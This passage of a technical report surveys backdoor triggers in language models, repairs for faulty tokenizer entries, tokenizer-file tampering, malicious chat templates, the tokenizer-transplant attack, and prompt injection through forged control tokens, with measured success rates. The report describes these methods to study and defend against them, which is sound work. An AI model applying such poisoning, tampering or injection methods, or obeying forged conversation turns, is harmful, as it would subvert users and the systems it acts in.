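A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, with no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor. The texts were at most 30 tokens long and came from a single setting, so this was not a full test of Microsoft's scan. But the result suggests that looking for memorized text may not work when every poisoned example is worded differently.

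In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal activity when the payload was already known. One of their example triggers is a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Ranking single tokens is even less suited to this task, because many different words can express the same situation.

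### What each method needs

| Method | Suspect's weights | Trusted reference | Running the suspect | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding shift (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Original model | No | Word frequencies |
| Embedding training (Jiang and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, with training | The suspect training data |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (Maloyan and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | The payload |
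| Weights-only ranking (Khilar) | Yes | Base model and clean fine-tunes | No | Time to run the base model on every token |
| TokenScanner (Liu and Zhang) | Yes | Base model and harmless adapters | Text encoder only | The tokenizer |
| Trigger in the Haystack (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | A final check that suits the payload |

All of these methods need the weights, so an outsider who can only send prompts to a closed model can't use them. ICLScan, an earlier detector for closed models, needs neither weights nor a reference, but the auditor has to know the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared ICLScan with their own scan on 36 of their models. ICLScan detected 13, even when given the exact payload, while their scan detected 31.

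Comparing a suspect model with its base can reveal only changes made after the base was trained. If an attacker poisons the pretraining data, the base already contains the backdoor, and subtracting the base may remove the evidence. Microsoft's scan avoids this problem because it needs no reference model, but the researchers tested it only on backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

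## Repairing entries and designing better vocabularies

Developers can repair most faulty entries in a finished model and can avoid many by building the vocabulary more carefully. Whether either approach helps against a deliberate backdoor is mostly guesswork, because in none of the tests described in this section did researchers plant a trigger and then check whether the remedy stopped it. The theory and the poisoning experiments suggest that a better vocabulary would remove some convenient one-token triggers but leave rare phrases available as triggers.

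### Why deleting a merge rule backfires

The obvious repair is to delete the merge rule that produces the faulty token. The model then receives the token's two pieces, which it probably knows better. Tang and colleagues tried this in *GlitchPatch* on all the entries that failed their repetition, spelling and counting tests.

On Llama-3.1-8B, deletion fixed 36.82% of the faulty entries (about 8,100) but broke about 10,300 that had worked, raising the overall failure rate from 17.17% to 18.91%. The failure rate also rose slightly on Qwen3.8-27B, from 11.86% to 12.74%.

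The damage occurs because longer tokens depend on shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a faulty entry, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure", which works normally. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer can't assemble "Infrastructure", so the model receives three pieces instead and fails on a word it used to handle. Also deleting the rules for the smaller pieces broke even more normal entries and did not consistently fix more faulty ones.

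### How GlitchPatch works

After the tokenizer runs with its merge rules unchanged, GlitchPatch replaces the ID of each faulty token with the IDs of other tokens that spell the same bytes. "Infrastructure" stays a single token, and GlitchPatch replaces "rastructure" only when the tokenizer outputs it as a separate token.

The program chooses the new spellings in advance:

1. List the ways to build the faulty token's bytes from entries that passed all three tests. These include combinations that the tokenizer's own merges would never produce.
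2. Rank the spellings by how often their pieces, and neighbouring pairs of pieces, fail in a few extra prompts. Keep the best eight.
3. Put each of the eight into complete prompts. A spelling has to pass one test each of repetition, spelling and counting. Twelve further prompts give it a score.
4. Try the highest-scoring spelling on four new prompts. If it passes them all, store it as a rule. Otherwise, keep the original token.

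The score in step 3 is

U = F/12 − 2R/P − 0.02 × A/8,

where F is the number of failed prompts that the new spelling fixes, R is the number of passed prompts that it breaks, P is the number that the original token passed, and A is the number of tokens it adds. The score must exceed 0.05. Suppose the original token passes four of the 12 prompts. A spelling that fixes seven, breaks one and adds two tokens scores 0.583 − 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.078, which is just enough. If it breaks two, its score falls to −0.42.

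Once the model is in use, GlitchPatch only requires looking up IDs in a table. Across ten models, it fixed an average of 85.10% of the faulty entries and lowered the average failure rate from 14.88% to 2.27%.

Most of the benefit comes from choosing a spelling separately for each token. In three of the models, replacing every faulty token with the two pieces it was merged from fixed only 38–44% of them. Spelling them out in single characters or bytes fixed at most 54%, even with no limit on length, while GlitchPatch fixed 85–89%. About 5% of the faulty entries in Qwen3.8-27B have no alternative spelling.

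The fix rate probably overstates how well the repairs work, because spellings are selected using prompts that test the same three skills as the final evaluation, though in different words.

### Why no normal entry got worse

Tang and colleagues report a regression rate of zero, meaning that no normal entry became faulty in any of the ten models. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the regression test checks normal entries and the table has rules only for faulty IDs. A prompt without any faulty IDs reaches the model unchanged, so with the same settings the model gives the same answer.

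The guarantee does not cover prompts that contain a faulty token. In those prompts, a new spelling could affect how the model processes the surrounding text, but the effect seems small. Across the ten models, a rule applied in 489 attempts at benchmark questions. In those attempts, five answers changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong.

GlitchPatch changes only the model's input, so the model can still output a faulty token. Developers also have to rebuild the table whenever they fine-tune the model or change the tokenizer. Rebuilding it took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight GPUs.

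### Three repairs inside the model

The three rival methods all change something inside the model. *GlitchProber* (2024) corrects activations, the values that neurons pass on, while the model is running. It finds neurons that are active for over 99% of normal tokens and others that are inactive for all normal tokens. When the input contains a faulty token, it raises the first group's values and lowers the second group's in some of the later layers.

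In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues introduce GlitchEdit, which edits a faulty token's embedding row without training by mixing in the rows of nearby normal tokens. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) add small sets of trainable weights to later layers and train them so that the model answers correctly about faulty tokens. A gate switches these weights on only when the input contains such a token.

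In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues compared all four methods. The table shows averages across ten models for entries fixed, five for realistic tasks, and three for unsafe answers to harmful requests.

| Repair | What it alters | Faulty entries fixed | Accuracy in realistic tasks | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.2% | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | Activations in later layers | 24.63% | 46.8% | 21.2% |
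| GlitchEdit | Embedding rows | 58.39% | 51.9% | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | Added weights in later layers | 70.73% | 57.9% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch | Token IDs in the input | 85.10% | 67.8% | 6.1% |

Tang and colleagues, who developed GlitchPatch, ran this comparison, and the rival methods did better in their own papers. *GlitchProber* reports an average repair rate of 50.06% on five older models, and Fan and colleagues report 86.88% for GlitchCleaner. The broad definition of a faulty entry does not explain the gap, because GlitchCleaner's fix rate was slightly lower, at 68.3%, when Tang and colleagues counted only repetition failures.

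Other differences may matter more. Fan and colleagues excluded partial characters and unreachable entries, which are hard or pointless to repair. They also trained GlitchCleaner on the prompt they had used to find the faulty tokens, which would raise its score on any test that reused that prompt. GlitchPatch may well be the best of the four, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

GlitchPatch's zero regression rate is only a small advantage, because the other three methods each broke less than 0.05% of normal entries on average. Fan and colleagues describe GlitchCleaner's added weights as having no effect unless a faulty token is present, so its regression rate should be zero for the same reason as GlitchPatch's. But Tang and colleagues count 713 broken entries across the ten models. They suggest that the added weights may respond slightly to other tokens, which doesn't fit Fan and colleagues'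 description.

Ordinary fine-tuning is a much worse option. *GlitchProber* describes an attempt to repair a Llama 2 chat model by training it on 3,000 examples of repeating strings. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, about the same as random guessing. Its success rate on programming problems fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. GlitchProber's own repair also lowered the MMLU score, but only to 41.7%.

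### Would a repair disable a backdoor?

None of the four repairs was applied to a backdoored model in the tests described here. GlitchPatch is the most likely to disable a trigger that consists of one faulty token, because the model would no longer receive the token ID it learned as the trigger. The backdoor might still work if the model also recognizes the string when it is split into other tokens.

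GlitchPatch would not affect a trigger made of normal tokens, such as Khilar's "Quartz ledger:". It might also miss a trigger that began as an under-trained token, because poisoning could train the token enough to pass the three tests, leaving it without a rule. Applying the table before training would not help much, because the poisoned documents would go through the same replacement and the model could learn the new spelling as the trigger.

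GlitchEdit changes the vector that the rest of the network receives, which might stop the network from recognizing a trigger. But the BERT backdoor that Shen and colleagues planted still worked after they replaced the whole embedding table with a clean one. GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner leave the original weights in place, including any that carry a backdoor.

Repairing an entry could hide evidence of a trigger, because an entry that used to fail the repetition test might pass it afterwards and still set off a payload in other prompts. Auditors should therefore search for triggers before they repair anything.

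### Matching the tokenizer to the training data

Building the tokenizer from the model's own training data prevents many of these faults, as the comparison of GPT-NeoX and OLMo suggests. Land and Bartolo also recommend processing text exactly the same way when building the tokenizer, training the model and handling users' prompts. They single out carriage returns and control tokens that appear as plain text.

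Matching the tokenizer's training data to the model's makes accidental failures rarer, but nothing suggests that it makes a trigger harder to learn. A phrase that is rare in the model's training data stays rare whichever sample the tokenizer was trained on. Land and Bartolo traced several odd entries in StarCoder2 to single documents, so attackers who can add text to the tokenizer's sample might even be able to give a string of their choice its own vocabulary entry. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much one document can add to a pair's count, but leave this to future research.

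### Trimming leftover fragments

Even a well-matched tokenizer keeps fragments like "entucky". PickyBPE, the method that Chizhov and colleagues propose, deletes them while it builds the vocabulary. After each merge, it calculates for both of the merged tokens

share = (number of times the pair occurred) / (number of times the token occurred).

If the share reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.9, the token hardly ever appears outside the new, longer one, and PickyBPE removes it.

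The small vocabulary built earlier from "on", "once" and "ice" shows how this works if we ignore the single letters. When "on" and "ce" merge into "once", the pair accounts for five of the seven occurrences of "ce", a share of 0.71, so PickyBPE keeps "ce". The next merge joins "i" and "ce" into "ice". Both remaining occurrences of "ce" follow "i", so the share is 1 and PickyBPE deletes "ce". The method can restore a deleted token if it later becomes frequent enough again.

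Chizhov and colleagues tested PickyBPE on translation. The table shows their English-to-German results with a vocabulary of 8,192 entries. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Threshold | Entries removed | Tokens needed for English text | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BPE) | 0 | 100% | 30.1 |
| 0.9 | 160 | 99.6% | 30.3 |
| 0.8 | 358 | 99.3% | 30.0 |
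| 0.7 | 588 | 99.1% | 30.6 |
| 0.6 | 805 | 98.9% | 30.3 |

New entries replace the removed ones, so the vocabulary stays the same size and text takes slightly fewer tokens. The differences in translation quality are within the margin of error (about 0.7). In a larger vocabulary, most of the entries that PickyBPE removed at a threshold of 0.9 were rare and had short embedding rows, while their replacements looked well trained. This is fairly good evidence that the method removes the right entries. The researchers lacked the computing power to test the method on large language models.

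In *Scaffold-BPE*, Lian, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 468 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Their method drops a token if a merge leaves it with fewer remaining uses than the next pair in line. It identified about 6% of a 32,000-entry vocabulary as leftovers, including "zona" from "Arizona". The tokenizer still uses these fragments to build longer tokens, but splits any that remain at the end.

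Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the amount of text differed slightly between the two tokenizers. The models with the trimmed vocabulary did better on common-sense questions, and the largest gained 2.1 percentage points on one benchmark and 2.9 on another.

### Trimming a finished model

*LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes leftover tokens from already trained models. It looks for tokens that are nearly always merged into longer ones and that have predictable neighbours. For example, " includ" is nearly always followed by one of a few endings, whereas "re" can precede many different word parts. In six widely used tokenizers, between 4% (BLOOM) and 10% (Gemma 3) of the entries made up of basic English characters met both conditions.

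Like GlitchPatch, LiteToken makes its changes after the original tokenizer has finished, so it avoids the "Infrastructure" problem. It splits any leftovers in the result and merges the pieces again without them. For example, " cor" and "ruptions" become " corruption" and "s". LiteToken also prevents the model from writing the removed tokens.

Sun and colleagues conclude that this preserves performance without retraining, but Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse on all six benchmarks, by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

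The researchers also misspelled words in 10,000 questions so that the original tokenizer would produce leftovers. For instance, "assembly" might become "asssembly", which splits into "ass" and "sembly". The misspellings lowered Qwen-3-8B's score by 1.78 points with the original tokenizer and by 0.82 with LiteToken. Only about half of this difference comes from better answers to the misspelled questions, where LiteToken raised the score from 79.66 to 80.16. The rest comes from the correctly spelled questions, where LiteToken apparently lowered the score from about 81.4 to 81.0.

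None of these three trimming experiments includes a planted trigger. Trimming removes some single tokens that an attacker might have used, but the strings can still appear in text. Without an entry for "entucky", the tokenizer spells it with several smaller tokens, and that sequence is as rare in clean text as the single token was. The counting model predicts that a language model that reads the whole sequence would learn the trigger just as easily. A backdoor already attached to a leftover entry might stop working if LiteToken removed that entry, but this too is untested.

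### Vocabulary size and weight decay

A smaller vocabulary has less room for rare entries. Land and Bartolo name a large vocabulary and mismatched data among the main causes of under-trained tokens, but their counts show that a vocabulary's size matters less than how carefully it is built.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
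| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 75 | 0.03% |

Command R+ has eight times as many entries as Llama 2 but a smaller share of confirmed cases. A small vocabulary also requires more computation, because it splits the same text into more tokens.

A smaller vocabulary should make single-token triggers somewhat less effective, because each remaining entry occurs more often in clean text, giving more clean examples to counteract the poisoned ones. Trigger phrases would remain as effective. The experiments described here don't test this, because they don't vary vocabulary size while keeping the trigger and the training data the same.

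Weight decay might make under-trained tokens less harmful. If developers apply it to every embedding row, an unused token gives the model a very weak signal instead of an arbitrary one. But decay also gradually erases what the model has learned about rare but useful tokens.

Developers apply weight decay to embeddings in different ways, but Land and Bartolo knew of no systematic comparison in recent language models. This report also includes no test of its effect on backdoors. Decay would weaken a trigger's embedding row between poisoned documents, but a backdoor can also be stored in other layers.

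### Checking after a small training run

Mistakes in a vocabulary are easiest to fix before the main training run. Land and Bartolo recommend searching for unreachable entries, which requires no model, and then training a small model and looking for under-trained tokens in its weights. Testing on a different collection of text can also reveal errors in how the main training data was prepared.

A small training run is a poor way to detect poisoned data. If 250 poisoned documents are spread through the full training data and the test run uses 1% of it, the run will include two or three of them on average. Souly and colleagues could not plant a backdoor with 100 poisoned documents, so the small model would almost certainly behave normally.

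### Bytes and characters

The most drastic change is to drop merged tokens and have the model read single bytes or characters. A byte-level model needs only 256 entries for text, plus any control tokens. It cannot have an under-trained entry like " SolidGoldMagikarp", because it always reads that string as 18 separate bytes. A few byte values would still lack training, but ordinary text can't contain them.

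This design differs from byte-level BPE, which many current models use. Byte-level BPE starts from bytes and merges them, and Land and Bartolo note that this leaves more fragments than merging whole characters does.

Reading text as single bytes makes the input much longer and usually slows the model down considerably. Researchers have tried to recover the speed by adding special layers at the start and end of the network or by varying the amount of computation in between. Land and Bartolo found that few developers had adopted these designs as of 2024.

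A less drastic option is Unigram, which starts with a large vocabulary and prunes it, and so leaves fewer fragments. In Chizhov and colleagues' comparison, it needed 14% more tokens than ordinary BPE for the same English text.

Byte-level models should have far fewer accidental failures caused by rare vocabulary entries, but they can still be backdoored. Koilakos and colleagues poisoned a version of Evo 2 that reads DNA one letter at a time, and it learned all three triggers. A character-level model may be particularly good at learning a long, rare sequence as a trigger, because it has to combine many characters to predict anything.

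That evidence comes from a DNA model, and none of the experiments described here plants a trigger in a byte-level model of ordinary text. Training two small models on the same poisoned text, one using BPE tokens and one using bytes, would show whether the number of poisoned documents needed to plant the trigger differs.

Byte-level models would also lose one possible defence. Randomly splitting a prompt into different tokens might disable some triggers in a BPE model, but a byte-level model can encode each string in only one way.

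## Risks in the tokenizer file: altered entries, forged control tokens and leaked data

An attacker who can edit a model's tokenizer file can change what the model reads or what its users receive without touching the weights. However, the attacks that researchers have documented on model-sharing sites used other methods. Even an unedited file carries risks, because many tokenizers turn text typed by a user into control tokens, and rare entries can reveal which datasets a developer collected.

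### Changing a single entry

Developers usually publish an open model's tokenizer as a text file beside the weights. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, the file is normally called tokenizer.json, and standard software loads it automatically. The file lists each entry with its ID, and anyone with permission to change it can do so in a text editor. Changing an ID there does not change the weights, which still correspond to the original numbering.

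NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes how an edited tokenizer file can alter a model's input or output. If the file gives "deny" the ID that belongs to "allow", a user can write "deny all unauthorized users" and the model receives "allow all unauthorized users". A change on the output side can make the tokenizer print "allow" when the model correctly answers "deny". Common tokenizer software does not check that each ID belongs to only one string.

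In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer published *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), which demonstrates three output-side changes. Each altered the text of a single entry. One change sent web addresses through another server, one replaced a harmless command with a destructive one, and one added an extra action whenever the model used a tool. Such changes are especially dangerous for AI agents because a program may act on the altered text before anyone reads it.

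Divyanshu reports that the method works with three common model formats. SafeTensors and ONNX models are affected when software loads their vocabulary from tokenizer.json, while GGUF models store the vocabulary inside the model file. Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the vocabulary, so models built on a tampered copy inherit the change.

Both companies have products to sell, and neither measured how often such an attack would succeed or go unnoticed. The method almost certainly works, since a tokenizer just looks up entries in a table. It is less clear how often an attacker could get an altered file onto someone else's system. NVIDIA assumes an attacker who can already write to the model's repository or the victim's local copy, and such an attacker may have easier ways to do damage. The user may also notice the change, since in the command demonstration the substituted command appeared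 in the model's report to the user.

### What attackers have done so far

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) also documents a real attack in May 2026 that used a copy of an OpenAI release. The copy showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The malware came from an accompanying script that users ran themselves, not from the tokenizer.

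*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a case from November 2026. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The attackers had altered the chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. Developers store the template with the tokenizer's settings, but it is separate from the vocabulary.

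In one group of these models, a certain phrase in the user's message made the template insert a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. This trigger and payload required no change to the weights or the vocabulary. In the other group, the template contained an instruction to start every answer with a command that would launch a program hidden in the model file.

Neither report describes an altered vocabulary entry. But Düzgün's tool detects malicious templates and hidden data, so the scan is only weak evidence that nobody has tampered with entries.

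### Checking the file

The simplest check uses a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. A developer publishes the hash, ideally with a digital signature, and users compare it with the hash of their own copy. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tokenizer manipulation among the supply-chain risks and recommends hashes and signatures for model files in general. NVIDIA advises checking the tokenizer while the system is running, because someone could alter a local copy after an earlier check. It also recommends logging token IDs, because this kind of tampering may not show up in logs that contain only text.

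A hash check cannot detect tampering if the attacker published the original file. It is also less useful for a fine-tuned or converted model, whose file may differ for legitimate reasons. In that case, an auditor can compare the vocabulary with the original model's, entry by entry. The vocabulary of a GGUF model has to be extracted first.

Even without a trusted copy to compare against, the tests for faulty entries should catch some changes. If "deny" and "allow" share an ID, another ID is left without text, which a count will reveal. If an attacker replaces an entry's text with a long string, the tokenizer will usually split that string into several tokens, so the entry fails Land and Bartolo's test, which converts a token ID to text and back.

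A clean swap, like the earlier example of "on" and "ice", is harder to detect. Both entries still convert to text and back correctly. The model also passes a repetition test, because when asked to repeat "on", it receives and returns the ID it learned for "ice", which the tokenizer prints as "on". A spelling test should expose the swap, because the model would spell "on" as I-C-E.

### When a model inherits another model's vocabulary

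Developers sometimes combine models from different families, whose vocabularies only partly overlap. Tokenizer transplant solves this by adding entries from one model, the donor, to the vocabulary of the other, the recipient.

The recipient needs an embedding row for each new token, and copying the donor's row would not work because the two models represent words differently. A common solution that needs no training relies on tokens that both vocabularies contain. The software finds weights w₁, w₂ and so on that approximately rebuild the donor's row from the donor's rows for shared tokens:

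donor's row ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

It then applies the same weights to the recipient's rows for those tokens:

new row = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

For example, if the donor's row for "kitten" is roughly 0.7 times "cat" plus 0.3 times "small", the recipient gets the same mixture of its own "cat" and "small" rows.

*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this step can be unsafe. Shared tokens relate to one another differently in the two models, so the same weights can produce a row that has almost no effect in the donor but a strong effect in the recipient. An attacker can use this to add a token that the donor almost never outputs but the recipient outputs often. The attacker also chooses the token's text, which could be an insult or a hidden mark.

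The researchers tested 65 pairs of models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their most detailed results cover all 20 pairings of five small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. They measured the share of answers containing the planted token on three sets of 256 prompts. In 10 of the 20 pairs, the token appeared in at least half of the recipient's answers on at least one prompt set, but in no more than 5% of the donor's answers on any set. In three more pairs, the recipient's highest rate was between 20% and 50%.

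They also used one donor, Gemma-2-2B, against 13 recipients from five families, with a different planted row for each recipient. The average rate exceeded 68% in ten recipients and 99% in eight of those. In the donor, it did not exceed 3% on any prompt set.

A high rate does not always mean the output is unreadable, because a token with a 1% chance at each position would appear in about 92% of answers that reach the 256-token limit. The table shows three of the pairs. Coherence is an automatic score from 0 to 1.

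| Recipient and donor | Answers with the planted token | Share of all tokens written | Coherence after a clean transplant | Coherence with the planted token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B, Qwen2-0.5B | 100% | 100% | 0.778 | 0.624 |
| Ministral-3B, Qwen2-0.5B | 65.8% | 9.4% | 0.919 | 0.956 |
| Ministral-3B, Gemma-2-9B | 96.5% | 23.5% | 0.925 | 0.832 |

The first recipient wrote nothing but the planted token, which any tester would notice. The other two still produced mostly readable answers.

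### Catching a bad transplant

Testing the donor is unlikely to reveal the problem, because its benchmark results barely changed. The Ministral example is weak evidence of this, since the donor's unchanged MMLU score of 24% is about what random guessing would achieve.

A search for under-trained tokens did little better. None of the 20 planted tokens resembled known unused tokens, and only five had unusually short rows.

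Later training did not reliably suppress the token. In two recipients, fine-tuning suppressed it mainly on prompts similar to the training data, and it still appeared in more than 87% of outputs on ordinary encyclopedia text. Merging the recipient with a clean model did not remove the token either, which is unsurprising because the clean model had no row for it and the researchers copied that row from the attacked model.

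Liu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the recipient before and after the transplant. An auditor can count how often each token appears in answers to varied prompts and rank the tokens by how much their rates increased. The auditor can also give the model an almost empty prompt. Common words should be the most likely continuations, so a rare token that ranks first is suspicious. If one token dominates across unrelated prompts, the researchers advise discarding the donor's files and starting again from a trusted source.

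They also derive a limit on how often a token that passes a check can appear. Suppose the auditor measures a new token's probability at many positions in test text, and rejects the token if that probability reaches q at a share s or more of the positions. If real prompts resemble the test text, a token that passes appears in at most this share of answers of T tokens:

1 − (1 − q)ᵀ + sT.

If q and s are both 0.0001 and answers are 256 tokens long, the limit is about 5%. If s is 0.01, the last term alone is 2.56, or 256%, so the formula guarantees nothing. A useful guarantee therefore requires tens of thousands of test positions.

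The researchers' website also suggests tracking the source of vocabulary changes. But Liu, Yu and colleagues say in *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* that they have not fully evaluated any of their suggested defences. Comparing token rates before and after the transplant should still work well against the attacks they tested, because the planted token appears in answers to ordinary prompts without a trigger.

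### How a user's text becomes a control token

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens. Reserved tokens mark where the system's instructions end, where the user's message begins and which text came from a tool. Each of these tokens has a written form, which anyone can look up if the model is open. Many tokenizers convert that written form to the reserved token's ID wherever it occurs, even inside a user's message or a web page the model is reading. An attacker can therefore write text that the model receives as a new turn in the conversation.

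In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested 256 tokenizers from the most downloaded text models on a public site. With default settings, every one converted at least one control string to its reserved ID when the string appeared in a user's message.

The usual safeguard is a setting that treats control strings as ordinary text, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained vulnerable with it on. The setting covers only tokens that developers have labelled as special, and many developers leave the markers for tool calls and reasoning unlabelled. With the setting on, 85% of Qwen's tokenizers and 72% of DeepSeek's were still vulnerable, but none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI were.

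Nameless tokenization stops any text from mapping to a control token, without changing the model. Each control token keeps its ID and embedding row. When the software prepares a conversation, it inserts the IDs of the real control tokens directly and encodes everything else as ordinary text.

One test used 16,415 altered control strings, with changes such as different capitalization, extra spaces or invisible characters. With no defence, 27.3% still produced a reserved ID. The usual setting reduced this to 5.1%, and nameless tokenization reduced it to zero because its design gives the tokenizer no way to turn text into a reserved ID.

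### What nameless tokenization prevents

Most attacks that use forged IDs still work when the forgery is prevented. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues gave five models a simple task, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and added an instruction to write a certain code instead. They varied only the marker in front of that instruction. The table shows how often the models wrote the code.

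| Text before the attacker's instruction | Standard tokenization | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

The forged user turn's success depended much more on the marker's appearance than on its ID. Even misspelled markers, which never produce a reserved ID, raised the success rate from about 62% to 93%. When the researchers reworded the instruction, the forged user turn worked slightly better with nameless tokenization (92.0%) than without it (90.8%).

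The forged system turn also became more effective on average. Nameless tokenization turns the false marker into ordinary text but leaves it in the user's message, where some models were more likely to obey it. Forged tool results seemed to become less effective, but only two of the models have a tool role, and almost all of the improvement came from Qwen3.8-27B.

Nameless tokenization helped some models more when the system message also told them to treat the user's text as data. With that warning, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed a plain instruction only 4.1% of the time but a forged user turn 98.3% of the time. Adding nameless tokenization reduced the rate for forged turns to 50.0%, and for Ministral 3 8B it reduced that rate from 99.0% to 23.3%. The warning alone stopped nearly all attacks on Gemma-4-31B, while GPT-OSS-20B obeyed nearly every attack with or without either defence.

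Average accuracy on prompts without an attack hardly changed, at 89.1% with standard tokenization and 88.9% with the nameless version. Both produced identical tokens for those prompts, and the researchers attribute the difference to random variation in one model.

Nameless tokenization also helps models answer questions about legitimate text that contains control strings, such as a developer's logs, where accuracy rose from 8.5% to 59.9%. Filters that deleted or replaced the strings reached at most 24.1%, because they removed information the model needed.

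Training a model to separate instructions from data can protect it better, but can also lower its accuracy. Attacks on one model trained this way succeeded no more than 0.3% of the time, with or without nameless tokenization. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for a similar model without that training.

Yang and colleagues tested only five models and two versions of the attacker's instruction, so their success rates do not predict the risk in a real product. But their audit is easy to repeat. A developer can put each control string in a user's message, run the message through the software that serves the model, and look for reserved IDs in the result. This doesn't require running the model. The same check on the software that prepares training data would show whether an attacker could put a reserved token into poisoned documents and use it as a trigger.

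### What rare entries reveal about training data

A vocabulary can also leak information about the text its developer used to build it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) was the first study of whether someone with only the tokenizer can tell if a given dataset was part of that text. A website owner or someone looking for private data might want to know this.

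Rare entries are the most informative about which data the developer used to train the tokenizer. Suppose a string has to occur 1,000 times to enter the vocabulary, and it occurs 900 times on one website and 300 times everywhere else. It becomes an entry only if the developer included that website. A common word would be in the vocabulary either way, so its presence doesn't show whether the website was included.

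Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, turned this idea into a more accurate test in October 2026. They train 8 to 20 "shadow" tokenizers on similar text, so they know which websites each one used. They then measure

rare share = (rare tokens in the website's text) / (all tokens in the website's text),

where a token is rare if few shadow vocabularies contain it. If the share is much higher with the target tokenizer than with shadow tokenizers that did not use the website, the target probably did use it. The full score combines this with two similar measures of rarity.

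They tested the method on 4,133 websites, half of which were in the target tokenizer's training data. The AUC in the table is the chance that a website from the training data scores higher than one that was not in it, so random guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups.

| Vocabulary size | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Used websites detected at a 1% false positive rate |
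|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.750 | 68.7% | 23.5% |
| 140,000 | 0.816 | 75.0% | 27.0% |
| 200,000 | 0.875 | 80.4% | 36.8% |

The best method Tong and colleagues tested had AUCs of 0.693 to 0.771 over the same range and needed 96 shadow tokenizers. But it detected slightly more websites at the 1% false positive rate for the two smaller vocabularies in the table.

Larger vocabularies leak more because they have room for rarer strings. Even at 200,000 entries, a positive result does not prove that a website was used. If only one in 100 candidate websites had been used, about 27% of the flags raised at the 1% false positive rate would be correct.

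The evidence comes from BPE tokenizers that researchers trained on English websites from a single collection. The method also requires similar text and knowledge of how the developer built the tokenizer. Tong and colleagues found distinctive tokens in OpenAI's and DeepSeek's vocabularies, but they could not measure the method's accuracy on those vocabularies because they did not know the training data.

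A larger problem is that the tokenizer and the model may have been trained on different text. Tong and colleagues argue that the tokenizer's training data is typically representative of the model's, and give the Reddit username "davidjl" as an example of a revealing entry. But GPT-4's misreading of that token suggests that the entry is poor evidence about the model's data, even though it is good evidence about the tokenizer's.

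### Reducing the leak

Removing rare entries reduces the leak but does not eliminate it. For a vocabulary of 200,000, Jain and colleagues had to remove around 115,000 entries to lower the AUC to about 0.59. Removing just the entries most distinctive of particular websites gave an AUC of 0.548, but an attacker who knew about the removal could raise it to 0.694, because those websites' text now split into more pieces than expected.

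Jain and colleagues also limited how much each website could contribute to the counts, much as Land and Bartolo had suggested for single documents. This nearly eliminated the leak in a vocabulary of 12,000 entries (AUC 0.523), but the AUC was still 0.725 at 200,000 entries. They did not test adding random noise to the counts while building the vocabulary, which might protect the data better.

Before releasing a tokenizer, a developer can run the same test on it with sensitive datasets. Because the developer knows which datasets were used to build the vocabulary, they can measure the leak directly. Counting how many sources contributed to each rare entry would also help find usernames and other strings that come almost entirely from one source.

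## The case for and against vocabulary audits before release

Developers should audit a model's vocabulary before release as routine quality control, because most of the checks take little effort and have found real errors. The case for requiring a full audit as part of safety review is weaker. None of the real attacks described in the previous section relied on a faulty vocabulary entry, and a clean audit is poor evidence that a model has no backdoor. However, a few checks on the tokenizer file are easy and clear enough to require.

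### What security guides and developers cover now

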